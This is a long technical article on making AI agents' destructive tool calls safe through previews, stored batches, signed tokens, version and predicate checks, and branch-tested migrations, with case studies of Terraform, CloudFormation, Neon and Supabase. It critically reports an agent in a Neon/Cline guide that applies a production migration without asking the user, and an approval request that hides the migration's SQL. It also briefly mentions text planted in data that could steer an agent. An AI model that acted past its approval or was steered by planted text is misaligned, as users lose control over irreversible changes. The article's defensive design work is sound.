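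The identifiers need to be sorted because a database can return the same rows in a different order the second time, which would change the hash. They also need separators, because without them accounts 104 and 12 would run together as `10412`, and so would accounts 1041 and 2.

The token contains a hash of the account list instead of the list itself, which keeps the token short. A comma-separated list of four-digit account numbers takes up about 1 kilobyte for 214 accounts and about 49 kilobytes for 9,786, while a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes for any number of accounts. Length matters when the token is a tool argument, because the model has to reproduce it exactly.

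A valid signature doesn't prevent someone from using a token twice. The MCP specification warns that checks on the user, the request and the expiry "do not by themselves guarantee single-use", and that servers which need this guarantee must enforce it themselves. For destructive operations, Körbächer recommends giving each token a unique number and recording which numbers the server has accepted. This requires storage, so signed tokens save less work for deletions than for questions such as "which region?", where the server doesn't need to record their use.

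### Terraform's saved plans

If the server has to store something anyway, it can store the whole batch, and the commit can refer to it. Administrators have worked this way for years with HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files.

```text
terraform plan -out=cleanup.tfplan
terraform show cleanup.tfplan
terraform apply cleanup.tfplan
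```

These commands save a plan, display it and carry it out. As HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains, Terraform makes only the changes listed in the saved plan. The last command accepts no planning options, because the file already contains the final decisions. It also doesn't ask for confirmation. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing the file as approval, even when the plan deletes resources.

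An agent might run `terraform plan`, show the result to a user, get a "yes" and then run `terraform apply -auto-approve` without the saved plan file. Terraform then makes a new plan and applies it without showing it to anyone. If a colleague has edited the configuration since the preview, the new plan may delete something that wasn't in the plan the user approved. Running `apply` with a saved plan looks almost the same in a log as running it without one, so a company that wants this protection should allow agents to run `apply` only with a saved plan.

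Terraform can also refuse an outdated plan. It keeps a record, called the state, of the resources it manages. According to one reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, every version of the state has a lineage and a serial. The lineage is an identifier that stays the same across the whole series of versions, and the serial is a number that rises with each new one. The plan file records both. If a plan has serial 41 and a colleague's change raises the state's serial to 42, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. This check ignores the plan's age, so a month-old plan passes if the state hasn't changed since.

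This check can reject a plan needlessly or accept an outdated one. The user who started the thread ran two workflows at once, and Terraform rejected the second plan even though the first workflow hadn't changed the content of the state. Terraform can also miss a real change because it compares only its own records, and deleting a server directly through the cloud provider's website doesn't raise the serial. A needless rejection is much less serious than a missed change, since making a new plan takes only a few minutes.

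### Change sets and stored operations

CloudFormation, the AWS counterpart to Terraform, keeps its plans on the server. It manages resources in groups called stacks, and a change set is a stored description of what an update would change in a stack. The user inspects the change set and then executes it by name. According to AWS's *ExecuteChangeSet*, CloudFormation uses the information supplied when the change set was created, so the user can't supply a different template when executing it. Once the call succeeds, CloudFormation deletes every other change set for the stack, because they describe changes to an outdated version of it. If the update fails, AWS's *Execute a change set for a CloudFormation stack* tells users to create a new change set.

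Binding a commit to its preview protects the user only if the preview is accurate. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one, and AWS points out that this ignores "drift", meaning changes that people have made to the resources directly. A user could therefore execute exactly the change set they had reviewed and still get an unexpected result. In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the actual resources (AWS, 2025).

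Some MCP servers for databases store the operation in a similar way. Glama's *confirm_destructive_operation* documents a third-party server for Supabase databases. The server rejects a risky operation the first time and returns an ID. After talking to the user, the agent sends the ID to a second tool, which runs the operation exactly as first submitted. The agent therefore can't introduce a mistake by retyping the query.

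But if the server has saved only the text of the query, `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE days_unused >= 365`, the database works out the matching rows again at the commit. The three accounts that reached 365 days at midnight would then be deleted too, even though the text hasn't changed. Glama's *preview_mutation* describes another database tool that returns a one-time token for a SQL statement. Developers of such tools face the same choice between saving the statement and saving the rows, and for deletions they should save the rows.

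### The design in code

The following pseudocode stores the batch. The server takes `user` from the login, and the model has no way to set it.

```python
def preview_delete(user, days):
    items, version = find_accounts_and_orders(unused_for=days)
    batch = save_batch(
        id        = long_random_string(),
        operation = "delete_accounts",
        arguments = {"days": days},
        items     = sorted(items),
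        user      = user,
        version   = version,
        expires   = now() + minutes(5),
        result    = None)
    return batch.id, describe(items)

def commit_delete(user, batch_id):
    with transaction():
        batch = load_and_lock(batch_id)
        if batch is None or batch.user != user:
            return "refused: no such batch"
        if batch.operation != "delete_accounts":
            return "refused: wrong operation"
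        if batch.result is not None:
            return batch.result
        if now() > batch.expires:
            return "refused: preview expired"
        if current_version() != batch.version:
            return "refused: data changed"
        delete_exactly(batch.items)
        batch.result = summary(batch.items)
        save(batch)
        return batch.result
```

At 14:00, an agent working for an employee named Maria calls `preview_delete` with an argument of 365 days. The server finds 214 accounts and their 1,900 orders, saves all 2,114 identifiers, and returns the description with a batch ID. Maria reads the description and agrees. At 14:03, the agent calls `commit_delete` with that batch ID and gets back "214 accounts and 1,900 orders deleted".

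The orders belong in the batch because a sales assistant might enter a telephone order for one of the old accounts at 14:02. Deleting the account with a cascade would then remove an order that Maria never saw. To prevent this, `delete_exactly` has to delete exactly the listed rows or nothing. The server deletes the 1,900 listed orders first and then the accounts. If the link between the two tables has the `RESTRICT` rule, the new order makes the second step fail, and the transaction undoes the first.

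In this example, the version is a counter that rises with every change to either table. This is the simplest check but also the most annoying, because a login by any of the 10,000 customers would make the commit fail. A busy company would want a more precise check, such as giving each account its own version number or rechecking that each account is still unused.

A signed token for the same batch would contain the following, with made-up values for the hashes and the version:

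```text
operation      delete_accounts
arguments      days = 365
items          SHA-256 of 2,114 identifiers: 5be1...c07a
user           maria
data version   88412
expiry         14:05
signature      HMAC of everything above: e93d...114f
```

The agent would send this token to the commit tool and repeat the 365-day argument. If one customer logged in and another account reached 365 days during the wait, the filter would still match 214 accounts. Comparing the counts would not reveal the change, but the hash would be different.

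### Misused tokens and lost replies

Both versions prevent the obvious mistakes, though the agent gets different replies:

| What the agent does | Stored batch | Signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Previews 365 days, then asks to delete at 30 days | The commit has no such argument | Refused, arguments differ |
| Presents another user's token or batch ID | Refused | Refused |
| Commits again after a successful deletion | Earlier result, nothing deleted | Refused, data changed |
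| Retries because the first reply got lost | Earlier result, nothing deleted | Refused, data changed |

Storing the batch prevents the agent from changing the arguments after the preview, but the agent can still send the ID of the wrong batch. Suppose it first previews 30 days by mistake, which matches 2,600 accounts, then previews 365 days and gets Maria's approval for the 214 accounts that match. If it now sends the ID from the first preview, every check in the code passes and the server deletes 2,600 accounts. CloudFormation deletes other change sets only after one is executed, which would be too late here. A better rule is to let each user have one open batch and cancel it whenever they start a new preview. The ID should also be long and random, because a one-digit error in a sequential ID like `batch-71`, used in the earlier example, could match someone else's batch, such as `batch-70`.

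The check on the user prevents one person's agent from using a token it found in a shared log. It does nothing if the company runs all its agents under a single login, which is easier to set up, because every request then comes from the same user. Each agent needs its own identity, or at least the identity of the person it works for.

Reusing a deletion token can do harm if an item has been restored since the first commit. Maria might notice at 14:04 that one of the 214 customers was included by mistake and restore that account from a backup. A second commit of the same list would delete it again. The version number prevents this because the deletion and the restoration both change it. Saved Terraform plans become unusable in the same way. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user tried to view a plan that Terraform was already applying and got the "stale"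 error. The plan stayed stale after the run failed.

If two identical commits arrive at the same instant, they can both pass the version check before the server deletes anything. `load_and_lock` prevents this by making the second call wait until the first has finished, so the second call finds the saved result. A server that relies only on signed tokens has no batch to lock, so it has to lock the accounts and orders before checking the version.

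Developers are most likely to overlook retries, because nobody has misbehaved. The server deletes the accounts at 14:03, the network drops the reply and the agent gets a timeout. The timeout doesn't show whether the deletion happened, so trying again is reasonable. The commit should therefore be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter article, quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The server also can't recognise a resumed call by its request number, because the protocol requires a new number for each attempt.

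Refusing the second attempt keeps the data safe but can mislead the agent. MainWP's server would return `PREVIEW_REQUIRED` for the retry, the same error it returns when no preview took place. An agent that reads this as "the deletion failed" will probably preview again. If the deletion was for a single named site, the agent soon finds that the site is gone. If the deletion used a filter, the new preview might list three accounts that have just reached 365 days, and the agent might delete them, thinking it is finishing the first job.

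When executing an AWS CloudFormation change set, a caller can attach a `ClientRequestToken`, a unique value it chooses, and send the same value when retrying. CloudFormation can then distinguish a retry from a new request. The token is optional, and the documented `TokenAlreadyExists` error doesn't include the outcome of the first attempt, which the caller can look up with a separate status request. For its Cloud Control API, which manages many kinds of resources through one interface, AWS strongly recommends including a similar token with every create, update or delete request.

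In the pseudocode, the batch ID already serves this purpose, and a retry gets the original answer. The code looks for a saved result before it checks the expiry, so an agent that retries at 14:10 learns that the deletion succeeded instead of being told that its preview expired. The server should keep results for longer than it accepts commits, perhaps for a day. Wording the repeated answer as "already deleted at 14:03" also helps keep the agent from adding the counts from both replies and reporting 428 deleted accounts.

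This assumes that the batch and the accounts are in the same database, so one transaction can save the deletion and the result together. Often they aren't, for example when the tool deletes files or calls another company's service. The server can then crash after deleting the items but before saving the result, and a retry would start the deletion again. It is safer to mark the batch as started, delete the items and then save the result. If the server receives a retry for a batch that is marked as started but has no saved result, it should report that the outcome is unknown and check which items still exist before deleting anything else.

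## Trying a database migration on a temporary copy

A migration is a change to a database's structure, such as adding a column or dropping a table. It is harder to preview than deleting 214 accounts because a list of the affected rows doesn't always show all the damage. Suppose the company asks its agent to remove the `region` column from the accounts table. All 10,000 accounts would lose a value, and a saved report that groups customers by region may disappear too. The agent can check whether the report would survive by running the migration on a copy of the database first.

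Copying a large database in full can take hours, but copy-on-write branching makes a working copy, called a branch, in seconds. A database stores its data in small blocks called pages, and a new branch initially shares all of its pages with the original database. When someone changes a row on the branch, the system writes a new version of the page containing that row for the branch and leaves the original page unchanged. The branch therefore behaves like a full copy but needs extra space only for the changed pages.

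Work on a branch locks nothing in the live database, unlike a trial deletion that is rolled back, so the branch can stay open all afternoon while people query it.

### Neon's two migration tools

Neon is a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases and offers copy-on-write branching. On 3 December 2024 it released an MCP server with a pair of migration tools, which Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *Neon’s MCP Server is Here*, listed as `start_database_migration` and `commit_database_migration`. According to Neon's *Changelog*, the current names, `prepare_database_migration` and `complete_database_migration`, date from 19 December. In the code that Neon published before a later redesign, the tools work like this:

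1. The agent calls `prepare_database_migration` with the SQL for the change.
2. The server creates a branch and runs the SQL there in one transaction. It saves the SQL, the database name and the branch's details under a random migration ID.
3. The server returns the ID, the branch name and the result, with instructions to test the change.
4. The agent tests the branch with `run_sql`, a general tool for running queries.
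5. The agent calls `complete_database_migration` with the ID. The server looks up the saved SQL, runs it on the parent branch and deletes the temporary one.

The last call takes only the ID, so the agent can't alter the SQL or choose a different database at that point. This ties the call firmly to the saved SQL, but not to the state of the branch. If the agent notices a missing index during testing and adds it with `run_sql`, the remaining tests run with an index that the main database won't get, because the server saved only the original SQL.

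If the agent leaves out the branch ID when running a test, `run_sql` uses the project's default branch, which is normally the live database. That is harmless for a query that only reads, but a test that deletes a few accounts would delete real ones. The tool's description includes an instruction to pass the ID, but the code doesn't require it.

Retries are another weak point because the commit code doesn't mark a migration as finished, so a retry after a lost reply apparently runs the SQL again. If the migration drops a column, the second attempt fails because the column is gone, and the database rolls back the attempt's other changes. But if every statement can succeed a second time, the retry repeats the changes. For example, a migration that only raises all prices by 10% would raise them by 10% again.

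### When the agent asks and when it doesn't

Neon's instructions to the model have been inconsistent about whether the user must approve a migration. In the first of two versions compared in Socket's *@neondatabase/mcp-server-neon*, the description told the model to ask the user and "never commit the migration" itself. The December replacement still told it to ask for confirmation, but the text the server returned after preparing a migration omitted that step and told the model to complete the migration "if satisfied". In the launch post, Gomes and Figueiredo wrote that the tools hint to the agent to commit the change "as it sees fit".

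In Neon's guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user asks for a `created_at` column. The agent prepares the migration, checks the branch and asks whether to apply it to production. It applies the change after the user replies "yeah do it". Neon's example for the code editor Zed follows the same steps.

In Neon's guide for Cline, another coding agent, the user asks for the same column and adds "use a temporary branch". The agent runs two queries on the branch, decides that the migration looks good and applies it to production without asking. The user may have wanted that, or may have meant the change to stay on the branch. Before each call, Cline displays which tool it wants to use, so the user may have had a chance to refuse, but the transcript includes no reply from the user.

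The Cline example also probably contains a mistake. The agent approves the result partly because the new column "is populated with timestamps". The table's rows existed before the column did, so the timestamps presumably show when the migration ran, not when the rows were created. This problem was visible on the branch, but the agent took the timestamps as a sign of success.

### The stateless redesign

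Neon later moved its server to Vercel, a hosting platform where successive calls can run in separate containers (isolated copies of the program). The saved migrations were in one container's memory. According to Neon's *Vercel Migration Diary*, a commit that reached a different container couldn't find them. Neon removed the storage and had the model carry the details from one call to the next:

```text
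Before:
complete_database_migration(migrationId)

After:
complete_database_migration(
    migrationId, migrationSql, databaseName, projectId,
    temporaryBranchId, parentBranchId, applyChanges)
```

The tool's new description, which RNWY's *Neon* reproduces, tells the model to pass "The exact SQL from prepare step". Nothing in Neon's documentation suggests that the server checks whether the SQL has changed. Neon's *CLAUDE.md*, its guidance file for coding agents working on the server, confirms that the server stores no state between the calls, so it has no saved copy to compare the returned SQL with. A signature would be another way to check the SQL, but neither that file nor the diary mentions one.

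According to the diary, the redesign was modeled on Neon's query-tuning tools. In Neon's earlier code, one of those tools, `complete_query_tuning`, runs whatever SQL the model supplies. It also takes a tuning ID, but the function that applies the changes never uses it. The migration tool very likely works the same way, in which case only an instruction to the model connects the tested SQL to the commit.

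| What goes wrong before or at the commit | Saved migration | Stateless version, as documented |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes the SQL | Impossible, the call has no such argument | The changed SQL runs on the main database |
| The model names the wrong parent branch | Impossible | The migration runs on that branch |
| The model names the wrong temporary branch | Impossible | The server deletes that branch |
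| The server restarts | "Migration not found" | The commit still works |

A model will rarely miscopy a short statement like `ALTER TABLE accounts DROP COLUMN region`. The risk is larger for a 200-line migration, or when the client shortens a long conversation and the model has to reconstruct the SQL from a summary. While testing, the agent could also read text that someone has planted in a table and be persuaded to send different SQL.

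The redesign did bring some improvements. Setting `applyChanges` to false cancels a migration and deletes its branch, and the names of temporary branches now begin with `mcp-migration-`, which makes abandoned ones easy to find. (The server could also refuse to delete any branch without that prefix, though the documentation includes no such rule.) A client that displays a call's arguments can now show the user the SQL just before it runs, instead of only a meaningless ID.

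Neon could have made these improvements and kept the binding. The diary lists a shared Redis store for sessions and a PostgreSQL database for login tokens, and either could presumably have held the saved migrations. A signed token would have worked without storage. The July revision of MCP replaced sessions with stateless requests, as *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains, so more developers will now face this choice.

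Neon's server still included the migration pair in September 2026, when Landgraf (2026) counted 104 tools in all in *Give your agent Neon tools*. An administrator can limit a connection to one project or to read-only access, which restricts what a wrong call can affect. Neon's generated tools also mark every operation that isn't a simple read as needing approval, but Landgraf describes such marks as "advice to the host".

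### What a copy shows

For the `region` column, a listing could return 10,000 accounts with the values they are about to lose. It wouldn't include the saved report unless the preview's author had thought to look for one. On a branch, the first attempt fails:

```sql
ALTER TABLE accounts DROP COLUMN region;
-- ERROR: other objects depend on it (view customers_by_region)

ALTER TABLE accounts DROP COLUMN region CASCADE;
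-- succeeds, and drops the view as well
```

A view is a saved query that people can use like a table. PostgreSQL's error message includes a hint to use `CASCADE`, and an agent trying to finish its task may well follow it. On the live database, that would remove the report. On the branch, the agent can follow the hint and then call another Neon tool, `compare_database_schema`, which lists the structural differences between the branch and its parent, including the missing view.

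Neon suggests a much narrower test. The tool's description gives the example of adding a column and then checking that it exists. The equivalent test here would confirm that `region` is gone, which isn't in doubt. A useful test checks what else changed and what still needs the column.

Even if the agent learns about the view, it may not tell the user. The description that RNWY reproduces instructs the model to leave SQL, data types and constraints out of its request for approval, and to include the migration ID, the branch's name and ID, and a brief result. A user could easily approve "I've removed the `region` column" without learning that the migration also removed a report. For a destructive migration, the client should show the user the list of structural differences directly.

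A branch with real data also exposes conflicts between the data and the new structure. If the company requires every account to have a different email address, PostgreSQL rejects the rule when two customers share one. If the company converts postcodes from text to whole numbers, the conversion fails on "SW1A 1AA" and turns "02139" into 2139 without an error. Someone who reads only the SQL could miss both problems, but a query on the branch finds them quickly.

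### What a copy can't show

No customers or other programs use the branch. If the company's billing software reads the `region` column every night, the migration and all of the agent's test queries can succeed on the branch, and billing still fails after the commit. Running the billing software's own tests against the branch would help, but someone has to know that the software uses the column.

Locking problems also don't show up on a branch with no traffic. PostgreSQL can drop a column almost instantly, but it has to block all other queries on the table while it does so. If a long report is reading the accounts table, the migration waits for it to finish, and every later query on the table waits behind the migration. A change that takes a fraction of a second on the branch can therefore make the live site unresponsive for minutes.

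Timings from a branch are only a rough guide, even for slow changes. Neon's earlier code gives each temporary branch a fixed quarter of a compute unit, the company's measure of processing power, while the live database may have far more. The same code runs every migration inside a transaction, where PostgreSQL doesn't allow the slower method of building an index that lets other users keep writing to the table. An agent using these tools has to build indexes the ordinary way, which blocks writes until the index is complete.

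Some teams handle this with a rule based on table size. In *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations*, Vaughan (2026) has the agent flag any `ALTER TABLE` on a table with more than a million rows as needing a tool that makes the change gradually. This is sensible, although the two tools he names, gh-ost and pt-online-schema-change, are for MySQL, not PostgreSQL. He also recommends adding new columns as optional, filling them in and then adding constraints, which avoids some long locks.

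The branch also doesn't include data that customers add to the main database after the server creates the branch. Branching isolates only the database, so a trigger that sends emails can still send them from the branch to the real addresses stored there.

These gaps are a reason not to let the agent apply the change to production. In another Neon guide, Claude Code tests a fix on a branch and reports what it found, and the team then deploys the change through its standard release process. This is slower, but the people who run a release are more likely than the agent to know about the nightly billing job.

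### Merging the branch or running the SQL again

Both versions of Neon's tools run the SQL again on the main database and delete the tested branch instead of merging it, so the result can differ from the one the agent tested. For example, if two customers have come to share an email address since the branch was created, a rule requiring unique addresses works on the branch but fails on the main database. When the whole migration runs in one transaction, that failure leaves the main database unchanged.

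Supabase's server has a `merge_branch` tool, which merges migrations and edge functions (small programs that Supabase runs for an application) from a branch into production. The merge transfers structural changes but not rows, so production presumably still has to run each migration. The advantage over Neon's redesign is that the model doesn't have to reproduce the SQL. Supabase's `apply_migration` tool records the SQL in the database as it applies it, and a merge can use that record.

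This binding has gaps too. Supabase describes `apply_migration` as tracked but doesn't say the same of `execute_sql`, its tool for ordinary queries, so a fix the agent makes with `execute_sql` during testing would probably be left out of the merge. The agent could also add a migration after the user has approved the branch and before the merge. Supabase mentions no way in its list of tools to tie a merge to the version of the branch the user saw.

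A Supabase branch may also be a weaker test. `create_branch` starts from production's migrations, and its description doesn't mention production's data. If the branch's tables contain no customer records, testing there can't reveal a duplicate email address, though the agent also sees less private information. If production has gained new migrations since the branch was created, `rebase_branch` brings the branch up to date. The agent should then repeat its tests, because the earlier ones ran on a different database structure.

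Neither approach is a good way to commit the deletion of 214 accounts. Running the filter again could delete 217. Replacing the main database with the branch would delete the right 214 but lose every order placed since the branch began. A row-by-row merge would have to compare the original data, the branch and the main database, and would encounter accounts that the agent deleted on the branch but a customer has just used. Software can detect that conflict but can't determine whether the company wants to keep the customer. The branch is useful for previewing the deletion, but the commit should still delete a saved list of accounts.

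## When the data changes between preview and commit

A saved list of 214 accounts stays the same even when the accounts on it change. If Maria takes three minutes to read the preview, any of those customers can log in before she approves it. If one does, she approves a stale preview, one whose underlying data has changed since the server made it. An expiry time doesn't detect such changes, so the server has to check the data again at the commit.

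### The race between checking and acting

Security researchers call this problem a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. A program checks that a condition holds, but the condition changes before the program acts on the result. In a classic attack on an operating system, someone swaps a file after a program has checked it but before the program uses it. The race can also happen without an attacker, such as when a customer logs in between the preview and the commit.

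A race like this caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025, in ordinary automation with no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes several copies of a program that apply plans for directing network traffic. Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. One copy made this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began a clean-up to delete old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that old plan even though it was now in use. This removed every address for the region's DynamoDB database service, and customers had trouble connecting for almost three hours. Checking the plan's age again as part of the overwrite would have prevented the outage.

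Agents make the gap longer because a language model has to read one result and write the next call. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench to study this. They took 66 tasks from an existing set of simulated banking, travel and office work and examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each. In 56 of the tasks, a later call relied on data from an earlier call staying the same. They then tested three defences with one model, GPT-4o:

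- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic detector, which looked for risky pairs of tools, found 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent produced.
- Fusing the two tools in a risky pair into one reduced the average gap between their actions from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

With all three defences, the share of runs containing the weakness fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the runs that the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is about 8 runs, or 12% of 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

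Combining the preview and the commit into one step would leave Maria no time to read the list before the deletion. The server can keep the steps separate and repeat the check as part of the deletion.

An agent that works through web pages has less protection. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that choose something on a page and then click it after the page has changed. On an administrator's page, a list that reloads between the choice and the click could put a different customer's delete button under the click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, listed only these two papers on this race condition in agents, so there is still little evidence.

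### 214, 213 or 211 accounts

Suppose that while Maria reads, 3 of the 214 customers log in and 2 other accounts reach 365 days without use. What the server deletes depends on its rule for the commit:

| Rule at the commit | Accounts deleted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything on the saved list | 214 | 3 accounts that customers have just used |
| Run the condition again and delete whatever matches | 213 | 2 accounts that Maria never reviewed |
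| Delete only listed accounts that still meet the condition | 211 | None |

The 213 looks like a small correction to 214, but five accounts have changed places. The safest rule is an intersection of two sets. Let B be the batch, M the accounts that meet the condition at the moment of the commit, and D the accounts that the server deletes:

```text
D   = B ∩ M

|B| = 214
|M| = 214 − 3 + 2 = 213
|D| = 214 − 3     = 211
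```

If the server stores the batch in a table called `batch_items`, one SQL statement applies the rule:

```sql
DELETE FROM accounts AS a
USING batch_items AS b
WHERE b.batch_id = 'batch-71'
  AND a.id = b.account_id      -- was in the preview
  AND a.days_unused >= 365     -- still meets the condition
RETURNING a.id;                -- 211 rows
```

The check and the deletion belong in the same statement. If the server ran a `SELECT` to confirm that the accounts were still unused and then a separate `DELETE`, a customer could log in between the two. Under PostgreSQL's default settings, as described in *Transaction Isolation*, the combined statement waits if a login is already updating account 1041. Once the login commits, PostgreSQL rechecks the `WHERE` clause against the updated row and skips the account because it no longer matches. If the deletion reaches the row first, the login waits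 and then finds no account.

This only works if a login changes `days_unused` immediately. If a nightly job calculates that column, an account that a customer used this morning still appears unused, and the statement deletes it. In that case, the condition should test the date of last use instead.

The attached orders complicate matters. Under the `RESTRICT` rule, the server has to delete them before the accounts, so it needs a short transaction:

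1. Lock the accounts in the batch that still meet the condition.
2. Delete the listed orders that belong to those 211 accounts.
3. Delete the 211 accounts.

Without the lock, a customer could log in after the server had deleted their orders, and would keep an account with no history.

Deleting 211 of 214 accounts is reasonable because each one qualifies independently, but some batches should be committed in full or not at all. For example, a batch that removes duplicate customer records deletes one copy because another exists. If a colleague deletes the other copy while Maria is reading the preview, nothing in the batch changes, but the commit would erase the customer completely. For such a batch, the server should also check the copies it is meant to keep, and refuse the whole batch if any are missing.

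### Global, version and predicate checks

Testing `days_unused >= 365` again at commit is a predicate check, which tests whether the conditions that made the operation safe still hold. A version check tests whether a record still has the version number it had when the server read it. A global check uses one counter for all the data and rejects the commit if anything has changed. The earlier pseudocode for `commit_delete` used a global check, as Terraform does when it rejects a stale plan.

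| Change before the commit | Global check | Version check | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer in the batch logs in | Refuses the batch | Skips the account | Skips the account |
| A customer outside the batch logs in | Refuses the batch | No effect | No effect |
| A customer in the batch changes their phone number | Refuses the batch | Skips the account | Deletes the account |
| A colleague adds "legal dispute, keep" to an account in the batch | Refuses the batch | Skips the account | Deletes the account |

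The last row is the best argument for version checks. Nobody wrote "no legal dispute" into the condition, so the predicate check allows the deletion of an account that the company must keep. A version check also catches changes that nobody expected to matter, but it can't distinguish them from trivial ones, such as a new phone number. The two checks work well together. If `batch_items` also stores each account's version number, adding `AND a.version = b.version` to the statement above applies both.

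Locking the rows during the preview would be impractical because the 214 customers couldn't log in until Maria finished reading, the same problem as with a trial deletion left open. It would also mean holding a transaction open while waiting for user input, which the PostgreSQL manual calls "a bad idea".

The other protection is PostgreSQL's strictest setting, serializable, which guarantees that overlapping transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time. PostgreSQL cancels any transaction that would break this guarantee, and the application has to retry it from the beginning. In practice, both protections start at the commit, so the server still has to check inside the transaction whether anything has changed since the preview.

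Google Cloud's `delete_database` tool lets agents delete an entire database in Firestore, Google's document database service. As with `delete_agent`, the agent can supply an etag as an optional version check, and a mismatch blocks the deletion with the error `FAILED_PRECONDITION`. Google's API design rules let a service require an etag for deletions, which would have been a better choice here.

An etag only detects changes to the content it covers. AIP.dev's interface design guideline, *Resource freshness validation*, describes an etag as a checksum of a resource's current content. For `delete_database`, that content is probably the database's settings, not its documents. If so, a colleague could add a million documents after the preview and the etag would still match. The guideline also allows weak etags, which can stay the same when only unimportant details differ. A weak etag for customer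 accounts could ignore phone numbers, which would place it between a version check and a predicate check.

### Comparing the checks in ShiftGuard

Zheng and colleagues compared these checks in a test suite called ShiftGuard. The first version, from September 2026, used only a simulator, and a revision added a real PostgreSQL database. ShiftGuard has sixteen operations that an agent might perform on a company's systems, such as deleting an unused file, disabling a former employee's account or promoting a data snapshot for others to use. Each has written conditions. For example, an agent may delete a file only if nothing refers to it and it isn't already deleted.

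The suite pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In the snapshot example, the agent reads that a snapshot has passed validation and is at version 17. In the harmful case, the snapshot then fails validation and moves to version 18. In one harmless case, a change to an audit counter also moves the snapshot to version 18. In another, a program writes a monitoring note elsewhere and the snapshot stays at version 17. An ideal check blocks the snapshot's promotion only in the harmful case.

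Three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) wrote 3,456 proposals, 1,152 each. The researchers froze these proposals and replayed them against every check, so any difference in the results came from the check, not from a new model answer. For the main PostgreSQL comparison, they used scripted proposals that were correct for the data the agent had seen, and they forced each change to happen in the gap before the write. They ran every check on the same 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one, and 320 no change.

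| Check | Unsafe writes, of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, of all decisions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version, recorded by the server | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
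| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The 45.5% is all 1,600 harmful changes as a share of 3,520 decisions. It reflects the mix of cases the researchers chose and isn't an estimate of how often agents do damage. A separate check gave no protection because the data always changed between the check and the write.

That is the worst case. When the researchers let the timing vary in another experiment, the separate check did nearly as well as the others, allowing unsafe writes on at most 0.2% of attempts. The gap between the check and the write lasted a fraction of a millisecond, so the data rarely changed during it. Without any check, writes were unsafe on 66% of attempts when the agent paused for 0.3 seconds and sixteen other programs were each changing data 20 times a second, mostly in harmful ways. A company whose software can't combine the check and the deletion should therefore still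 check just before deleting.

The predicate check's 74.4% is better than it may look, because many of the harmful cases had no safe way to finish. Cases where another program had already produced the intended result, for example by disabling the account first, also count toward the score. The row lock scored higher partly because it made the other program wait until the agent had finished, so the harmful change didn't happen between preview and commit. For Maria's customers, that would mean the server deletes an account and the login fails a moment later.

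The added time hardly matters for a deletion that waits minutes for approval. Needless blocks matter more, and their frequency depends on what other programs are doing. With sixteen other programs running, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when seven-tenths were. At seven-tenths, the predicate check safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version check 33.5% and the global check 3.5%.

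These figures probably overstate the case against version checks for bulk deletion. A ShiftGuard operation changes one record, so a block stops the whole operation. In the customer example, a deletion with version checks would leave the one changed account for the next preview and delete the others.

### Version numbers copied by the model

The version check in the table used the version number the server recorded when the agent read the data. When replaying the models' proposals, Zheng and colleagues also tested a check that used the version number the model had written in each one. That check allowed unsafe writes on 4.9% of decisions, while the check using the server's number allowed none.

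The mistake happens when a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. All of the unsafe writes in the 4.9% figure came from Phi-4-mini. It wrote a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals and caused unsafe writes on 14.7% of its decisions. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, had a similar rate, 14.8%, in a separate set of proposals. The Qwen and Gemma models, including two larger ones, copied the number correctly and never exceeded 1.1%.

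Large commercial models would probably copy the number reliably too, but there is little reason to depend on it, because in the stored-batch design the server keeps the version numbers and the model passes back only a batch ID. If the model does have to copy a version identifier, a long etag is safer than a counter, because a miscopied etag almost certainly matches nothing, while a miscopied counter may well match the next version.

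A better model can't avoid this race, because the data changes after the model has read it. In the simulator, Gemma4-31B and the smaller Gemma4-8B both made unsafe writes on 41.7% of decisions when they had no check. The models' stated confidence was little better than chance at predicting which actions were safe.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A predicate check depends on its list of conditions, and the researchers tested this by introducing errors. The check let through every change that revoked a permission when they removed the condition on permissions or had the check read permissions from an out-of-date cache. When the check looked at the wrong record, it let through 36% of all harmful changes.

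They also tried five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover:

| Hazard | Predicate check | Version and global checks |
|---|---|---|
| Something starts using a file before the agent deletes it | Missed | Missed |
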